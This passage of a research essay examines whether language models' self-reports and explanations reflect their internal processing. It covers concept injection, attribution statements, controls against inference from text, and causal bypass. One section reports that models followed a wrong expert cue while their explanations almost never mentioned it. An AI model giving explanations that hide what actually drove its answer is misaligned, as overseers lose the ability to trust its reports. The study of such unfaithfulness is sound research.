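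*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) changes the answer to fit the explanation, without training the model. A model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes every part of the question that the explanation did not credit, and the first model answers the edited question. On questions with hints, the correlation between a detail's effect on the answer and how often explanations credited it rose from 0.274 to 0.873 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 in Gemma-4-12B. The method suits details that should not affect the answer, such as a job applicant's sex. With retrieved documents, it might delete a passage that the model needed but did not credit.

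### Why accurate statements need not be introspective

Zhou and colleagues claim that CREDIT makes models more accurate, but not that it makes them introspective, because an outsider can often predict influence too. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the answer with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's attribution statement raised this to 0.87. But when the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, the AUC reached 0.91, and the statement added only about 0.03.

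The statement is still useful because a user who asks a question usually doesn't know whether the suggestion is correct. But the model could produce much of it by judging how hard the question is and how likely it would be to find that answer without the suggestion. According to Zhou and colleagues, establishing introspective access would require cases where nobody could predict the influence from the supplied information.

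## Telling inner access from inference and artefact

A model's statement about which parts of its input influenced its output can be accurate because the influence can be inferred from the text. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a hard question and the model repeats it, anyone who knows the right answer can guess that the suggestion mattered. Experiments that alter a model's activations avoid this problem, but almost any disturbance can change what a model writes next. The model's report may therefore change for reasons unrelated to what the altered activations represented.

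### Reports alone cannot identify their cause

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, states the difficulty mathematically. It compares two ways in which a report R could arise:

grounded: R = g(H, C, D, ε)

prompt-bound: R = φ(C, D, name of the state, η)

H is the hidden state that the report is about, C is the prompt, D is any worked examples in the prompt, and ε and η are random noise. Only the grounded mechanism takes H as an input.

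Suppose a model reports "context" 70% of the time for a certain prompt. A device that prints "context" with probability 0.7 would match this rate without reading any hidden state. If the device had the right probability for every prompt, no collection of ordinary reports could distinguish it from a model that reads H. A real model could hardly store a probability for every prompt, so it is unlikely to work this way. But to tell the two apart, researchers have to alter H while leaving the text alone, or alter the text in ways that should not affect the report.

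The paper tries the second approach on three models with 7–9 billion parameters. It shows each model answers written under steering toward one emotion, such as anger, then asks what the model would answer if researchers steered it toward another, such as joy. A score compares the wording of the prediction with steered answers for both emotions, and is positive when the prediction is closer to those for the wrong emotion. Without examples, the scores were between −0.025 and −0.012. With four wrong examples, they rose to between 0.030 and 0.114. These shifts were small compared with the scores of answers actually written under the right steering, which were between −0.96 and −0.75. The models were also not steered while making the predictions, so they had no such emotional state to read. The test shows that examples can sway a model's prediction about itself, but provides little evidence about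 whether a model can read a state it is in.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense: privileged access and second-order computation. A model without privileged access may only be predicting its own behaviour from the prompt. Second-order computation requires the model to represent something about the representations it uses for the task, for example that it guessed an answer.

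Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive reads the label from its hidden states, and nobody calls this introspection. They compare second-order computation to reflection in some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For a source report, the model would need to represent something like "this answer came from the document", not only "this document is relevant".

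They have no direct test for second-order computation, but they describe evidence that would support it. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to express less confidence. Researchers should also be able to separate it from whatever normally triggers it, such as an unusually large activation.

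### Predicting the balance from two names

Singh and colleagues tested the first condition on a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had asked whether models know how strongly context and memory compete in their own processing. In one example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and asks where he worked, although the correct answer is Paris. To measure how strongly each city was present, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the hidden states from every layer as the model wrote its answer. They inserted each one into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue:

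dominance of an answer = share of inserted states whose continuation mentions it

The researchers sorted these scores into three groups, gave each model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label new cases. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the models monitor their own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the same labels from two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London". The classifiers' input was only the starting vectors of those words, before any layer had processed them, and contained no sign that the prompt included a false statement. The table gives accuracy on a test with equal numbers of examples from each group, where chance is 0.33.

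| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, context's answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, context's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers also scored higher on the original, unbalanced test, although some of their leads over Llama were no larger than the variation between runs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how common a subject is in training text, which affects both what a model remembers and how readily it accepts a contradiction. The wording of a passage similarly helped text-only classifiers in Brink and colleagues' experiments.

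The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the model had only 30. The models may also have used their hidden states, even though the names would have been enough. The reanalysis therefore shows that the models' success is not evidence of access, but not that they lacked it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, which raised the model's estimate of that answer's dominance. But a model that bases its estimate on the names would respond the same way, since the injection changes how it represents one of those names.

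Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when models predicted labels derived from their own activations. The labels came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations in short descriptions of people's actions, so a model could do well just by judging the actions. When the researchers trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels instead, it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

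### The case for a functional definition

Researchers who define introspection by its function can accept these results and still reject the second-order condition. Comșa and Shanahan, for example, require only an accurate report and a causal link from the internal state to the report. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise use functional definitions, but object to the stronger meaning that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests.

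One reply is that the second-order condition is hard to apply even in principle, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The condition may also exclude much of what people call self-knowledge. On some accounts, people understand their own minds by the same inferences they use to understand others. On other accounts, people answer "do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. If these methods give people self-knowledge, a model that infers the source of its answer from the available evidence might have self-knowledge too.

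I find this reply persuasive for source reports, where users need only a reliable causal link. It does not defend the study of competing beliefs, because a functional definition that requires a causal link still excludes a report based only on two names. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) takes a similar position, reserving "introspection" for reports that are accurate and arise from the process they describe.

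### Disturbances and outside observers

When researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices, the model can't infer the answer from the visible text. But in the usual experiment, something is unusual in exactly the trials where the activations were altered. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone but used an unusual prompt, such as one insisting that the model was obsessed with sushi. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 11% of trials with an injection, 49% of trials with the insistent prompt, and none of the ordinary trials.

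Singh and colleagues also let models answer, as a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B chose "injected thought" for 40% of real injections and "manipulated prompt" for 38%. These reports seem to depend on a general sense that something is odd. But Singh and colleagues point out that a real monitor might represent a thought's content without representing its source, so the model's failure to tell the two cases apart does not rule out such a monitor.

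Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, proposes three baselines that a model's self-report should beat. The first is a run in which nothing has changed. The second is a random change calibrated to disturb the output as much as the change being tested does, which controls for the model noticing damage in general. The third is an unaltered model that serves as an independent observer and reads only the visible text.

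None of the eight models Ferrara tested distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. For the two models with the most data, the combined AUC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. However, linear probes detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. A copy of Qwen trained on this task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in a test with new alterations. The information was therefore available, and the test could detect when a model reported it. The untrained Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence partly separated the two kinds of run, with an AUC of 0.647.

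Ferrara's observer test is more useful for its design than for its results. Ferrara planned to use three observers: the same model, a stronger model and a trained classifier, but the reported experiments used only the same model. In the main experiment, the model was questioned before it had written anything, so the observer saw only the task. These limitations hardly affect a negative result, but a positive one would need the stronger observers.

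For source reports, a fair observer should see the documents, the question and the answer, and should have as much relevant training as the model. Zhou and colleagues' classifier came close to meeting this standard. Once the classifier was given information about whether a user's suggestion was correct, adding the model's own statement did little to improve its predictions.

Models sometimes report accurately without special training for the task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and added a vector to the activations over one of them. The vector was four times the typical size of an activation. The model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the researchers added the vector at the first layer and 37.7% when they added it six layers later, compared with 11.1% by chance.

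A linear probe found the sentence 99.1% of the time with the first-layer injection, and 37.2% of the time even when the model's weights were still random. So the transformer's structure alone passes some trace of a large disturbance on to later positions. To report the sentence, the model may only need to learn to read this trace, which is a much narrower ability than explaining why it gave an answer.

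### An expert opinion that explanations leave out

A model might use a cue while writing an explanation that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for such hidden use. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. They then had to explain, in at most 48 tokens, why they had chosen the expert's option.

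| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

Eftekharizadeh checked for mentions by hand and found only eight that the automatic search had missed. In seven of those, the token limit had cut off the explanation just before the word for the expert, so longer explanations might mention the expert more often. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.1% of explanations when it had followed the suggestion and 16.7% when it had resisted. When it had resisted, the prompt required it to justify an option it had not chosen.

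#### Components and copied activations

Researchers often look for a few components that account for most of an effect, but those components may matter for writing fluent text in general. Eftekharizadeh compared the most important components with random ones of the same type from the same layers, and required the top components to have at least twice the effect. They had 1.85 times the effect, which was also too small relative to its variation to meet the study's standard.

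Another approach is to copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. This moved the measured output by 0.194, but activations from a run where the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside activations, whatever they represented. When Eftekharizadeh used neutral text of matched length to keep the word positions aligned, the expert's choice made a difference of −0.0017, indistinguishable from zero.

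#### A direction for the expert's choice

The main test looked for the expert's choice in the residual stream at the last token before the answer. It treated the activation h as a sum:

h = α(question) + β(named option) + noise

Here α is the question's contribution and β is the contribution of the option the expert named. If the same question appears once with option X and once with option X′, subtracting one activation from the other cancels α. Combining many such pairs gives an estimate of each β. The direction v from X to X′ is β(X′) − β(X), scaled to a length of 1.

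These estimates predicted the differences between paired activations on new questions with an R² of 0.94–0.97, where 1 is perfect. The expert's choice was therefore easy to read from the activations. To see whether the explanation depended on it, Eftekharizadeh erased the component along v:

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

The study then measured how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word moved toward those for a prompt naming X′. A score of 1 would mean that they moved as far as actually changing the expert's choice would move them.

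In Llama-3.2-3B, where R² was 0.95, the score was 0.0028, with a 95% interval of 0.0022–0.0035. This was the largest score in the study, though it was about 0.3% of the effect of changing the prompt. It clearly exceeded the effect of random directions drawn to match the natural variation in the model's activations, so the direction would have looked causal if this had been the only control.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting with the option labels scrambled at random for each question, so that "B" might become "E" in one question and "A" in the next. The new direction should no longer represent which option the expert had named, but erasing it still produced 61–76% of the effect of erasing the original direction. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger disturbance does not explain the result. Under a rule set before the final test, the original direction would pass only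 if the upper confidence limit for this share was below 50%, so it failed.

This control may be too strict. An R² of 0.95 means that nearly all the difference between paired activations depends on the named option. The scrambled direction is still a mixture of those differences, so it may retain some information about the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh also warns that scrambling changes which options are paired, and so calls the comparison a stress test rather than a clean isolation of that information.

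There was even less evidence that the other two main models used the direction. Erasing it had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component along v with its value under the other cue had a detectable effect, but only about 0.01% as large as that of changing the prompt.

#### A partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction had no clear effect, but replacing the component had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020–0.00075). This exceeded both the random and the scrambled controls by enough to pass every part of the rule.

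A check found that the edits differed in size, which makes the pass harder to interpret. Although all the directions had the same length, replacing the component along the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as replacing it along the scrambled control, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. The larger edit could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported the imbalance and kept the result as a pass under the original rule.

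In all four models, an effect could also depend on whether the expert agrees with the answer instead of on which option the expert named. The explanation always concerns option X, so changing the expert's choice from X to X′ changes both. Source reports have the same ambiguity when a model checks whether a document matches its answer.

#### Why a failure means "not established"

An explanation may have drawn on the expert's choice even if a test of this kind fails. Eftekharizadeh altered one direction, at one position and in one layer, but the explanation might depend on several positions together or on information that a single direction cannot capture. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3 in the Llama and smaller Qwen models. Information is often easiest to read soon after it enters the network, but the explanation may use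 it elsewhere. The expert's sentence also stayed in the context, so the model could still read it directly from later positions, bypassing the edit. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the tests did not establish that the explanation used the expert's choice.

### Applying the controls to cache transplants

The transplants by Afendulev and colleagues pass the control that the study of competing beliefs failed. The visible text was the same before and after each transplant, so an observer who read only the conversation would have made the same prediction both times, but the model's report changed in every eligible run. This is much better evidence than the accuracy of the original reports, which an observer could have predicted from the type of document. However, the access is privileged only compared with that of an outsider who cannot run the model.

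The transplants also pass the test that undermined Eftekharizadeh's copied activations. Transplants from another run with the same type of document left every report unchanged, so inserting an outside cache was not enough to change the reports.

The evidence for the fitted directions is strong but less complete, because their controls match size and geometry but none uses a direction fitted to scrambled labels. Such a control would be useful, although directions fitted to scrambled labels would have to produce a much larger effect here than in Llama-3.2-3B to explain the result. The fitted directions reversed nearly all reports at the strongest setting, whereas the effect in Llama-3.2-3B was a fraction of a percent of the natural one.

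Controls of this kind can't establish whether the trace represents that evidence was available or that the model used it. Second-order computation is also untested. The directions work across different kinds of fact and influence which source the model follows, so they have some of the generality and downstream use that Singh and colleagues look for. But a signal that a document is relevant could have both properties without representing anything about the model's own processing.

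### Applying the controls to trained self-prediction

Li and colleagues compared Qwen with a strong outside observer, Llama, which had the same training examples. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen, which is evidence of privileged access relative to Llama, but not relative to a closely related model. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when both predictors could see the response.

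Training also creates the risk that a model will report an internal signal accurately by using something correlated with that signal. For example, if a neuron is usually active on French text, the model can learn to report a high value whenever it sees French, without reading the neuron. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass.

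Tang and colleagues trained models to report individual neuron activations, attention weights and features from sparse autoencoders. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers replaced the real value with a different one, many reports did not follow. For signals in late layers, away from the end of the text, performance fell to chance. They then added altered values to the training:

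loss = w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on altered values) + β · (drift from the original model)

The weights w and β set the balance between the three parts. With this training, reports followed the altered values much better and stayed accurate on natural ones. The advantage on natural values was larger for unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, which suggests that reading the actual signal also generalises better. But a model trained on some neurons or layers could not report on others without further training.

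Accuracy on new examples therefore cannot rule out causal bypass in Li and colleagues' predictions, or in attribution statements trained with CREDIT. Guo and colleagues' test with nonsense questions is better evidence, because the answers were arbitrary and nobody could have worked them out from the text.

Guo and colleagues found overlap between the activations behind answers and those behind explanations. Some of this overlap could come from components that matter to any output, as in Eftekharizadeh's first test, but they are unlikely to explain most of it because the overlap was much weaker in the untrained model.

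Atkinson and colleagues tested for shared computation without using the content of the reports. They used Qwen3-32B to repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learns to choose for imaginary characters. Early in training, the model already chose well, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. The correlation later reached 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its preferences.

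The researchers then used new characters to train 32 pairs of small additions to the model, with one of each pair trained on the early version and the other on the later version. They measured how much each part of an addition mattered for choosing and how much it mattered for reporting. These two patterns of importance had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate ones. Both members of a pair had the same training data and chose well, so the difference is unlikely to come from general skill at the task. However, shared components do not prove that the report depends on the particular preference it describes.

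A stronger test of attribution statements would change how much a model relies on a passage without changing the text, then check whether the model's statement changes to match. Afendulev and colleagues' steering can already change which source supplies an answer. Researchers could steer a model trained with CREDIT in this way, then rerun it under the same steering with the passage removed to check whether its statement is still correct.
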